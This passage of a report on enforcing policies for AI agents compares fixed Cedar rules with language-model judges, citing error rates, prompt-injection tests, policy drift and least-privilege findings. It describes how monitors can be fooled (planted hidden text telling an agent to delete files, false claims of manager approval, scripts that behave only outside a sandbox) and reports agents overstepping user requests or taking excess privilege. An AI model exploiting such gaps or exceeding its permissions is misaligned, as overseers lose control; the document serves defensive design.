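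MENTOR uses one model to translate the manual into logic and a second to review the translation by writing example runs and labeling each one as compliant or not. Software compares the labels with the translated rules and sends any disagreements back to the models. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules capture every requirement, since both models may misread a sentence in the same way.

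Two people, or a person and a model, can also make the same mistake. Under the airline policy in Yu and colleagues' test, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but passengers can change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both flight changes and cabin changes, and so did the hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations. Comparing the two sets of rules therefore couldn't reveal the mistake. Yu and colleagues identified four wrongful refusals after another language model reviewed the refused calls against the full policy.

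The same model also reviewed 160 of the changes that agents had made, and the review showed that the hand-written retail rules missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. With those cases added, the measured violation rate under the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. But in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules, the model made errors that the conversation records clearly contradicted.

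None of this work measures what share of bad translations a human reviewer would catch, but Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 people concrete access requests alongside rules from AutoCedar and from direct translation. The participants preferred AutoCedar's rules in 82 of 98 answers, often because those rules stated the limits more explicitly. Similarly, the retailer could ask a support manager whether a loyal customer should get $900 back without approval. That question is easier to answer than whether a page of Cedar is correct.

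Omissions are harder to review because there is no rule to read. NOMOS produced candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections in the retail policy, and 21 of the 40 violations that still occurred with its gate in place concerned two requirements it had no rule for. The retailer should check its own document sentence by sentence for the rule that enforces each one. In Cedar, a missing `forbid` may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, whereas a missing `permit` soon leads to complaints about refused refunds.

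## When should a language model judge whether an action is allowed?

Some sentences in a company's policy make poor Cedar rules even when translated carefully. Suppose a finance team forbids emails that reveal its quarterly results before their release. Code can compare the recipient with a list of company addresses and search the text for "revenue". But the search would miss an email that hints at good results to an investor without using that word, and it would flag a harmless email that quotes last year's published revenue.

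A check for whether an action serves the user's request is just as hard to code. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested fixed checks on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. In 15 of the 16 false alarms, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the list of permitted recipients didn't account for this.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of these rules, and human labels suggested the share was lower. Permission patterns can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

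An LLM judge can at least read the text.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google released a preview of a language model judge in November 2026. Administrators write rules in plain English, which Google calls semantic governance policies, and the model applies them directly to each proposed tool call. Amazon's service instead translates English rules into Cedar.

The enforcement point is Google's Agent Gateway, which intercepts the model's response before the agent's harness receives it. If the response proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the judge:

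- the user's current prompt
- the rules for this agent and this tool
- the list of available tools
- the conversation so far
- the proposed call and its arguments

The judge also receives the agent's system instructions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*.

A call has to pass two checks. One compares it with the company's rules, and the other with what the user asked for. The second check is on by default and works even if the company hasn't written any rules. In Google Cloud's example, a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the judge denies an $89 refund even though the customer asked for it.

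After a denial, the engine replaces the model's response with a message, so the harness never receives the tool call. The message normally includes the judge's reason, but Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how to use fixed text instead. Fixed text would suit the retailer because a detailed reason could help a fraudster rephrase the request. The engine also logs each verdict with its reason.

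### Three calls from a finance agent

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's main example. A finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The agent's model proposes three calls:

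| Proposed call | Company rule | User's request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Complies | Matches | Allow |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Violates | Matches | Deny |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Doesn't cover deletion | Doesn't match | Deny |

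In the second case the engine blocks the whole email, including the investor's copy, because the company's rules outrank the employee's request.

A fixed rule could stop the second email by forbidding all mail to outside addresses, but then the agent couldn't send an investor the date of the annual meeting. A rule against deletion would stop the third call, but it would also stop the agent from clearing out old drafts for an employee who wants them gone. Unlike these rules, the judge can block one email or deletion and allow another.

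### Missing facts and reported approvals

Google warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. It recommends keeping other controls in place and first trying the rules in log-only mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so developers have to turn streaming off. It also doesn't check text-only replies, so if the finance agent's model typed the results into its answer to an outsider, no tool call would trigger the judge.

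A missing setting can also disable the check. The gateway forwards only requests whose web path matches its configuration, so if a developer moves the agent to another model provider and forgets to add the new path, the engine returns no verdict.

The judge needs the facts that a rule depends on. Google advises putting the earnings date in the agent's system instructions, because otherwise the judge may not be able to tell whether the results are still secret. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that look normal but break a rule because of something outside the conversation, such as who a recipient is or what a document is for. A judge can't catch these by reading the conversation more carefully. The paper's system, Sentinel, keeps a graph of such facts, applies the proposed action to a copy of the graph, and tests seven fixed conditions on the result.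 With better data, fixed checks can therefore catch some violations that seem to require judgement.

The conversation may also contain false statements. In an example from Google Cloud's advice on writing rules, a marketing agent may not start a campaign without a manager's approval. The judge blocks the first attempt but allows the call after the user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget. Google presents this as correct behaviour. Trusting the user's word may be acceptable for an employee whose name is in the log, but if the retailer used such a rule for refunds above $100, a fraudster would only have to write that a supervisor had agreed.

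Like AWS, Google advises administrators to state exact limits. A rule against refunding "angry shoppers" outside business hours fails because it doesn't define anger or the time zone. But once somebody has reduced a rule to "refunds of at most $80", Cedar can enforce it exactly, whatever a customer says.

### From GuardAgent to Auto Mode

Two research systems from 2025 were designed to constrain the model's judgement with code. GuardAgent, by Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, used a language model to turn a safety requirement into a plan and then into a program that checked the agent's action. ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li, extracted rules from policy documents, selected the ones relevant to an action, and checked them using both model reasoning and executable code.

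Auto Mode, the judge in Claude Code that Tether outperformed on traceable runs, has been tested more widely. Fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The judge then checks everything else in two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it gives a verdict.

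The second stage reduced false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent for a command that overwrites the project's history.

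### How often judges are wrong

Other tests have produced very different error rates:

- *StepShield* (2026) tested a judge on recorded runs, some of them by agents that had gone rogue.
- *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on four policies for travel-booking agents.
- *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measured a judge on agents that remember earlier tasks, separately for breaches of confidentiality and for unauthorised actions.
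- besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of Auto Mode by Ji and colleagues, who wrote requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent could touch.

| What the judge had to detect | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions by coding agents (Auto Mode) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Rogue agents | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Breaches of booking policies | 4 of 42 (10%) | 121 of 165 (73%) |
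| Breaches of confidentiality | 1 of 62 (2%) | 95 of 793 (12%) |
| Unauthorised actions | 9 of 64 (14%) | 26 of 791 (3%) |
| Overstepping an ambiguous request (Auto Mode) | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The table can't be used to rank the judges, because the judges, models and tasks all differ. It does show that a miss rate on one task does little to predict the rate on another. Auto Mode missed 17% in one test and 81% in the other, partly because Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Some of the actions also never reached the judge, because a fixed rule had already allowed them. Among the kinds of action that do go to the judge, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

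A company would most want a judge for confidentiality rules. On these, the judge caught nearly every violation but raised more false alarms than true ones. Some of the false alarms were about leaks the judge had made up.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. In the *StepShield* test, 8.1% of the runs were rogue, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. Suppose the same judge reviewed the retailer's 2,000 refund conversations a day, and only 2 of them (0.1%) contained a violation:

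```
correct alerts:   0.954 × 2     ≈   2
false alarms:     0.056 × 1,998 ≈ 112
share correct:    2 / 114       ≈   2%
```

Auto Mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 8 false alarms. That rate comes from the work of Anthropic's programmers, so the retailer would have to measure the rate on its own conversations.

### When the text of a command hides the harm

A language model can judge an action only from the information it receives. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines whether `clean` deletes only the build files or the source code too, so a model that receives only the command can't tell which it will delete.

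For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with Auto Mode. A stricter judge that read the whole dialogue reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks.

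Their own system, CAPER, runs the command in a sandbox first. It gives the judge a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file or tried to use the network. If the judge refuses, CAPER restores the earlier state and tells the agent why:

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
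| The dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Using the prediction prevented slightly more harm, but the judge could tell the two kinds of task apart only when it used the observation. Tether also runs commands in isolation first, but it applies fixed rules to the result. CAPER's approach suits questions that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether deleting particular files was part of the job.

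The median approval took 3.2 seconds, compared with well under a millisecond for a fixed rule in the same process. Wu and colleagues didn't test CAPER against an attacker who adapts to it, for example by using a script that does nothing harmful until it has left the sandbox.

### Verdicts that change, and text that attackers write

A language model usually gives the same verdict when it judges the same case again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged eight times for each of 774 incomplete code reviews whether the agent had admitted the gaps. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

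Rewording the rule is riskier. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that assessed the same recorded run under four wordings of one policy. In the run, an agent republished public-health material. Under one wording, the judge rated the run safe and praised its educational purpose. Under two others, it rated the run unsafe because the agent hadn't checked the copyright. If the retailer's legal team edits a sentence without intending to change its meaning, some verdicts may still change, and no solver can list which ones.

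Taking a majority of several verdicts doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude missed most errors in other models' answers and repeated sampling didn't help. Those models are old, but majority voting has the same limit with newer ones.

The more serious objection is that an attacker may have written part of what the judge reads. A planted delivery note that can mislead the agent might mislead the judge too. Anthropic therefore removes tool results and the agent's prose from the judge's input, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. An agent that has been persuaded by an argument then can't pass it on to the judge. But the judge also can't tell whether the agent looked up an account number or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version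 missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with Auto Mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent. In the same test, OpenAI's comparable judge reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

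Removing tool results from the judge's input doesn't protect the retailer from its own customers, because the judge still has to read their messages. The intent check doesn't help either, because a fraudster does want the second refund.

### What fixed rules miss

Defenders of language model judges can reply that a predictable rule is of little use if it can't detect the violation. The pattern-based guard in the *StepShield* test caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, and about 91% of its alerts were false. Fixed rules did far better in Tether's test, where they could rely on accurate facts about files and destinations, but the test excluded the runs that needed a judgement about content.

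A language model can also apply sentences in a policy that nobody has turned into a rule. When Yu and colleagues had a model review changes that customer-service agents had made, it flagged 14 that the hand-written rules had passed, including one in which the agent hadn't recalculated a price. But it misjudged many of the simpler clauses, which is a reason to give it only the rules that code can't handle.

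The retailer would therefore keep rules about amounts, owners and approvals in Cedar. A language model might judge whether an email reveals another customer's details or promises compensation that the retailer doesn't offer.

### Three ways to combine a judge with fixed rules

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the verdict can do:

| Role of the judge | If it wrongly approves | If it wrongly objects |
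|---|---|---|
| Narrows what the fixed rules allow | The action still has to stay within the fixed rules | Legitimate work stops |
| Supplies a label to a fixed rule | Only rules that use the label go wrong | Those rules block legitimate work |
| Refers cases to a person | No person reviews the action, but the fixed rules still apply | A person loses some time |

Google uses the first arrangement. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* presents the judge as a layer on top of the gateway's access rules, so the judge can only add refusals. If a customer persuades the judge to approve a $380 refund, the retailer's $100 rule still blocks it. A customer who lies convincingly can still get a $95 refund, and an overcautious judge can refuse refunds to honest customers.

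Auto Mode differs by letting some fixed rules approve an action without the judge. This saves time on harmless actions, but a careless rule can let harmful ones skip the judge too. For example, many users had permitted every Python command, and a Python script can do almost anything, so Auto Mode now ignores rules that broad.

In the second arrangement, the model answers one narrow question and a fixed rule decides what follows. Sapien's yes-or-no checks work like this, and so does the evidence field in Microsoft's specification. The retailer could have a classifier label each email before Cedar evaluates it:

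```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has reveals_account_data &&
  (!context.reveals_account_data ||
   context.recipient == context.customer_email)
};
```

An email that reveals account data may go only to the customer's own address, which the harness takes from the login. If the classifier crashes and supplies no label, the rule blocks the email. Text planted in the email might produce a wrong label that could let the account data leak, but it can't raise a refund limit or create an approval. Narrow questions may also be easier to answer. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests models on long written policies, two of OpenAI's open safety models did much better when given one rule at a time with the relevant context.

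A fixed rule will enforce a wrong label as strictly as a right one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that chose the permissions for each task. Under strict enforcement, a task would fail if the classifier removed a permission the agent needed. A small fine-tuned model removed such a permission in 21% of tasks and Claude Haiku did so in 11%, though Haiku also left more risk in place.

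Referring cases to a person makes false alarms less harmful, if there are few of them. Reviewing the 114 daily alerts in the retailer's example would take staff nearly two hours at one minute each, and almost every alert would be a false alarm, which people quickly get used to. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and had little to lose, so a manager who is responsible for the refund budget may be more careful.

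Auto Mode escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that keeps trying, but only after a few attempts. If the judge missed each dangerous action with an independent probability of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure should be lower, because a judge that has refused something once will probably refuse it again. For an irreversible action, such as a large payment, the retailer would do better to have a fixed rule send the first attempt to a person.

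## How are policies kept up to date?

A rule can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the tools, people and facts it depends on change. A stale rule may fail open, which lets through actions the company would now forbid, or fail closed, which blocks legitimate work. Both could happen to the retailer:

| What changes | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The refund tool gains an option to pay onto a gift card, and no rule covers it | The vendor renames the refund tool, so the permit stops matching and all refunds stop |
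| The agents | A new marketing agent runs under the support agent's identity and can issue refunds | A new agent for French customers has its own identity, which the refund rule doesn't include |
| Staff roles | A supervisor moves to marketing but keeps a $500 refund limit | A trainee becomes a supervisor but keeps a $50 limit |
| A business fact | The company postpones its earnings date by a week, but the ban on emailing the results ends on the old date | The company publishes its results early, but the ban continues |
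| A threat or a law | Thieves take over customers' accounts and claim refunds, which the rules treat like any others | A new law gives customers two years to return faulty goods, but the agent still refuses refunds after 90 days |

The retailer can avoid some of these failures by keeping changeable facts out of its rules. If the rule on quarterly results reads the earnings date from the finance team's calendar, nobody has to edit the rule when the date changes. Changes to tools are harder to handle this way, because the rules refer to the tools' names and arguments.

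### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes, and many of those wouldn't affect a policy rule.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry where developers list MCP servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a company already using a server gets no notice when it moves and can't tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the retailer couldn't use it to learn that the refund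 tool had a new option.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of servers had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, according to a summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). Kraishan's share is higher partly because it leaves out servers with a single version and covers up to eleven months. The 89-day study also found that a company that rechecks only the servers that change often would miss too many rewritten descriptions.

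Checking a server's version number isn't enough to tell whether its tools have changed. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools behaved differently, although every server still reported its original version.

Amazon's gateway normally keeps its own catalogue of tools. According to AWS's *MCP servers targets*, the gateway refreshes this catalogue when an administrator sets up or edits the connection to a server, or requests a refresh. Someone therefore has to notice that a server's tools have changed before the catalogue is updated. In another mode, the gateway fetches the list of tools from the server each time, but then a new tool can reach agents before anyone has considered a rule for it.

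### A rule against gift-card refunds

Suppose that in October the payment vendor adds an optional `destination` argument to the refund tool, so that customers with expired cards can take a refund as a gift card. An administrator refreshes the catalogue, and the support agent starts to offer gift cards. In November the fraud team finds that thieves are taking over customers' accounts and asking for refunds on gift cards, which are hard to trace. The team proposes a rule:

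```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input has destination &&
  context.input.destination == "gift_card"
};
```

When the team submits the rule, AWS checks it against the tools and rules that exist that day. If the vendor renames `destination` to `payout_method` in January, the rule will stop matching and thieves will be able to get gift cards again. The retailer should therefore revalidate all its rules whenever the catalogue changes. Google's gateway has a similar gap. According to Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies*, it checks that a rule's target exists when an administrator attaches the rule, but not when the agent makes a call.

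### What a change newly allows

Cedar Analysis can also compare the new set of rules with the old one by looking for requests that one set allows and the other denies. For the gift-card rule, it should find that the new set allows fewer refunds and changes nothing else.

Other edits are easier to misread. In an example from AWS, an agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. Somebody adds a condition to the exception, so that it now applies only if the order contains limited-edition products and has more than 200 items. The rule is longer and looks stricter. With *q* as the number of items, the two versions are:

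```
old:  q ≥ 50  AND NOT  limited
new:  q ≥ 50  AND NOT  (limited AND q > 200)
```

The solver first looks for an order that only the new version allows. Such an order must contain limited-edition products, or the old version would have allowed it too, and it must have between 50 and 200 items:

```
limited  AND  50 ≤ q ≤ 200
```

An order of 73 limited-edition items fits, so the agent could now discount it:

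| Order | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 73 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |
| 73 limited-edition items | Deny | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |

The solver then looks for an order that only the old version allows and finds none, because such an order would have to both contain and not contain limited-edition products. The report therefore marks the discount rule as "more permissive" and the refund rule, which nobody edited, as "equivalent". Whoever made the edit can then decide whether the company wants to discount limited editions.

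### Replaying recorded requests

A comparison shows which requests get a different verdict, but not how many customers make them. To find out, the fraud team can run the draft on November's log. Suppose the log contains 60,000 refund requests, 1,500 of them for gift cards, and complaints from account owners later showed that thieves had made 50 of the gift card requests.

The draft would have blocked all 1,500. But the team notices that the thieves had usually reset the account's password a few days earlier. The login system can record this in the customer's token, so the team adds an exception for everyone else:

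```
unless {
  principal.hasTag("recent_reset") &&
  principal.getTag("recent_reset") == "no"
};
```

If the token lacks this information, the gift-card refund stays blocked. The team replays the log again:

| Draft | Thieves' requests blocked (of 50) | Honest requests blocked (of 59,950) |
|---|---|---|
| No gift-card refunds | 50 | 1,450 |
| No gift-card refunds after a recent password reset | 45 | 105 |

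A replay needs a log of every fact the rule uses. If November's log left out password resets, the team would have to get them from the login system's records. A replay also can't show what would have happened after a refusal. An honest customer might have accepted a refund to a card, and a thief might have waited a week and tried again.

Logs are better at revealing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded privilege an agent's defences leave open, explains that honest runs never use the privilege that matters, so it doesn't appear in logs. It therefore tests each defence with calls the agent didn't make. The retailer could likewise add made-up thefts to the replay, such as a gift-card refund from an account whose email address changed an hour ago, which the password rule would allow.

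Sistla and colleagues used recorded runs to write the policy for Tether, the engine that tracks sensitive data through an agent's commands. A language model drafted rules from a description of the environment and the safety goals. The researchers ran each draft on recorded runs to find rules that needed revision, and checked in Lean that the policy still met its seven guarantees. They repeated this until the policy met the guarantees without blocking too much harmless work. The proofs are useful because loosening a rule is the easiest way to stop a false alarm, and a proof fails if the looser rule breaks a guarantee.

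They cite SELinux, a system of mandatory access rules for Linux, as a precedent. The security community took around five years to develop practical policies for it. Policies for the retailer's three tools need far less work, but a company whose agents can run any program has a problem closer to SELinux's.

### Trying the rule on live requests

The team fitted the password rule to November's thieves, so it may do worse in December. Log-only mode tests it on new requests without affecting customers. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the engine evaluates a draft next to the live rules and records whether it matched and whether it would have changed the verdict:

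| Request | Verdict from the live rules | What the engine records about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| $38 to the customer's card | Allow | No match |
| $38 to a gift card, password reset yesterday | Allow | Match, would change the verdict to Deny |
| $380 to a gift card, password reset yesterday | Deny, because of the $100 limit | Match, no change |

The number of changed verdicts is the main sign of whether a rule is ready. AWS says that a sustained zero means the rule won't block current traffic, which is true when a company adds a rule but can be misleading when it plans to replace one. Suppose the retailer wants to lower the agent's limit from $100 to $80 and tests a new $80 permit in log-only mode. The count stays at zero because the live $100 permit still allows refunds between $80 and $100. The retailer would have to test a forbid on refunds above $80 instead.

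An administrator can also put the whole policy engine in log-only mode. This suits a first deployment, but it suspends every rule, including the $100 limit. Google's gateway has a similar audit-only setting, which lets all traffic through and records what the access rules would have blocked, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway*. Testing one new access rule this way on a live gateway would switch off the others. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* recommends using the setting in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, though fewer unexpected cases will come up there because it has no real customers.

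Once the fraud team trusts the rule, it switches the rule to active mode, and enforcement starts within a few seconds. If many complaints follow, the team can return the rule to log-only mode without deleting it.

### Why most blocks fall on honest customers

In the invented November log, the password rule is quite accurate. It catches 90% of the thieves' requests and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.2% of the honest ones. Yet most of its blocks are mistakes, as with the LLM judge's alerts, because theft is rare:

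```
thieves blocked:     0.90 × 50        =  45
honest blocked:      0.00175 × 59,950 ≈ 105
share correct:       45 / 150         =  30%
```

The share of blocks that are correct falls if the rule deters thieves. If they make only 5 attempts a month, the rule catches 4 or 5 of them and still blocks about 105 honest customers, so only about 4% of the blocks are correct.

This is the base-rate fallacy, and Sistla and colleagues warn that it applies to Tether too.

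The 105 honest customers complain to the support team, while the thieves don't complain and nobody sees the money that the rule saved. So the support manager asks for exceptions. The manager might propose allowing gift-card refunds of up to $20 by adding a condition to the forbid:

```
context.input.amount_cents > 2000
```

Like the limited-edition discount, the extra condition loosens the policy. A thief could take several $20 refunds until some other limit stopped them. The retailer might then add exceptions for loyal customers and for Christmas, each reasonable by itself, until the rule blocks very little. Comparing each version with the original rule, as well as with the previous version, would show how much the exceptions have loosened the rule overall. A rule can also depend on the current time, so the retailer can give each exception an end date.

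In this case, referring the blocked requests to staff would be better than making an exception. The rule blocks 150 requests a month, or about five a day, so the harness could refer them all. A thief would then have to persuade a staff member, though honest customers would wait a little longer.

Staff could also record why each refund was blocked. If the agent keeps choosing gift cards when customers never asked for them, the retailer should fix the agent's instructions rather than the rule. The five thieves the rule missed won't appear among the blocked refunds, so somebody should also review a sample of the refunds it allowed.

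### Agents in the middle of a task

A new Cedar rule applies from an agent's next tool call, even halfway through a conversation, so it can stop the agent from keeping a promise it has already made. For example, a retailer's agent might email a customer to promise a gift card refund just before a new rule blocks such refunds. The retailer can make this less likely by having the agent issue the refund before it sends the email.

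*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) tested two ways to handle an action that an agent prepared before the policy or the evidence behind it changed. One always abandons the action, and the other rechecks it under the current policy. In a simulation where such changes affected about 20% of transactions, abandoning the actions allowed 80.1% of all transactions to complete, while rechecking them allowed 92.8% to complete without letting an invalid change through. An engine that evaluates each call as the agent makes it already does something similar to rechecking.

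Rules that depend on the session's history are more disruptive to change. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal rule in Amazon's gateway, AWS ends the open sessions because their recorded history no longer fits the rules. The agent's next request fails with an error (HTTP 409), and the harness has to start a new session and send the request again. The new session has an empty history, which affects the retailer's rules in different ways:

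| History before the change | Effect of the restart |
|---|---|
| The customer has received $76 of the $100 session total | The total returns to zero, so the customer could receive $176 in all |
| A manager has approved a $380 refund | The approval is gone, so the agent has to ask again |
| The agent has looked up the order | The agent has to look it up again before a refund |

The restart can therefore let agents exceed limits and block actions whose prerequisites were already met. If the harness doesn't handle the error, the conversation stops. The retailer could make such changes at night, when few conversations are open, and keep a separate total for each customer in the payment system. The gift-card rule has no temporal condition, so adding it shouldn't end any sessions.

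### How long old decisions last

Companies often run many copies of a policy engine, and a change takes time to reach them all. Until it does, one copy might allow a refund that another would block. Copies of Open Policy Agent download their rules from a central server, which keeps them up to date "in an eventually consistent manner". In a sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, each copy checks for new rules every 10 to 20 seconds. An open-source gateway from agentic-community can enforce Amazon's policies itself, and its sample settings use a refresh interval of 30, presumably seconds.

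A 20-second delay hardly matters for the retailer because, with 2,000 refund conversations a day, fewer than one would start during that time on average. A copy that loses contact with the server is a bigger risk because it may keep using old rules, so the retailer should monitor which version each copy has.

Tokens can keep outdated facts in use for much longer. A supervisor who moves to marketing may keep the $500 refund limit until the next day if their role is stored in a 24-hour token, unless the engine looks up the role at each call.

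An enforcement point may also cache verdicts, saving them for reuse instead of querying the engine again. Reusing an "allow" for up to a minute does little harm for an order lookup, but it could let the same refund through repeatedly without adding to the running total. The retailer should leave refunds out of the cache and clear the cache whenever a rule changes.

A decision can also become outdated when the agent changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares ways to tie a permission to the agent that received it. Canceling the permission after any change to the agent catches every change but also rejects many harmless ones. Canceling it only when the agent's tools change misses other changes, such as a change in whom the agent can delegate to.

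### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Suppose the retailer lets its support agent create discount codes for a spring sale, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. Every check described so far would pass, because the tool exists and the rule works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

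Most measurements of unused permissions concern people and ordinary software. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 2.4 million users of business applications used less than 4% of their permissions over 90 days. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud accounts in which the figure was 1%. An agent that borrows an employee's rights can also use the 96% or more that the employee doesn't use. Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool, either. In another study that the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

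There is less evidence on agents themselves. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load) and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) took actions beyond what the user's task needed. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) describes a survey in which 33% of agents had access limited to what they needed, although 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access.

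Another survey, of 205 security and platform leaders, found 4.5 times as many security incidents at companies that gave AI systems excessive permissions, according to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026). The permissions may not have caused all of the difference, because companies that are careless with permissions may be careless in other ways too. Both Oso and Teleport sell access-control products.

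Even an accurate count of unused permissions understates how much access could be removed. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it once, on any record. The support agent issues refunds every day, so its refund permission counts as fully used. But if it never refunds more than $60, the retailer could lower the $100 limit without affecting anyone. The retailer would learn this from the refund amounts in the log, not from a list of unused tools.

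Removing a permission can also break rare but legitimate work. The agent might send replacement gift receipts only in December, so a 90-day log from the summer would show that permission as unused. The retailer can test the removal in log-only mode with a rule that forbids the action. If that rule would have changed no verdicts over a full year, the permission is probably safe to remove. For a dangerous permission, such as creating discount codes, a year is too long to wait, so the retailer should remove it when the sale ends and restore it if somebody needs it.

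## What does an organisation gain and lose by centralising its policies?

The fraud team's rule on gift-card refunds works only if it covers every agent that can issue refunds. Suppose the retailer now has three: the support agent, a second one for French customers, and a returns agent. If each agent's team keeps its own rules, the fraud team has to get three teams to make the same change, whereas with one central set of rules it makes the change once.

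A company can centralise three things, and it can centralise any of them without the others:

| | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A security team writes them for every agent | Each team writes them for its own agents |
| Where the decision happens | Every request goes to one decision service | Each machine runs its own copy of the engine |
| Where enforcement happens | All tool calls pass through one gateway | Each harness or target system blocks its own calls |

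A company that routes every agent through one of Amazon's gateways can centralise all three. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can write the rules without changing any agent's code. Open Policy Agent can combine central rules with local decisions, because each copy of the engine downloads the rules and evaluates requests itself. Companies often control coding agents in a similar way, by having the program on each developer's laptop apply central rules.

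An outage of a central decision service can stop every agent, while copies of the service on separate machines can keep working. A mistake in a central rule reaches every agent under either arrangement.

### Company-wide bans and team permissions

The retailer can have both central and local authors. In Cedar and Dogwood a forbid overrides any permit, so the security team can write company-wide forbids and leave the permits to the teams. Suppose the security team forbids every agent to refund more than $500:

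```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount_cents > 50000 };
```

The support team keeps its permit for refunds of up to $100. The returns team, whose staff have already inspected the goods, permits its own agent to refund up to $800:

| Request | Company's forbid | Team's permit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
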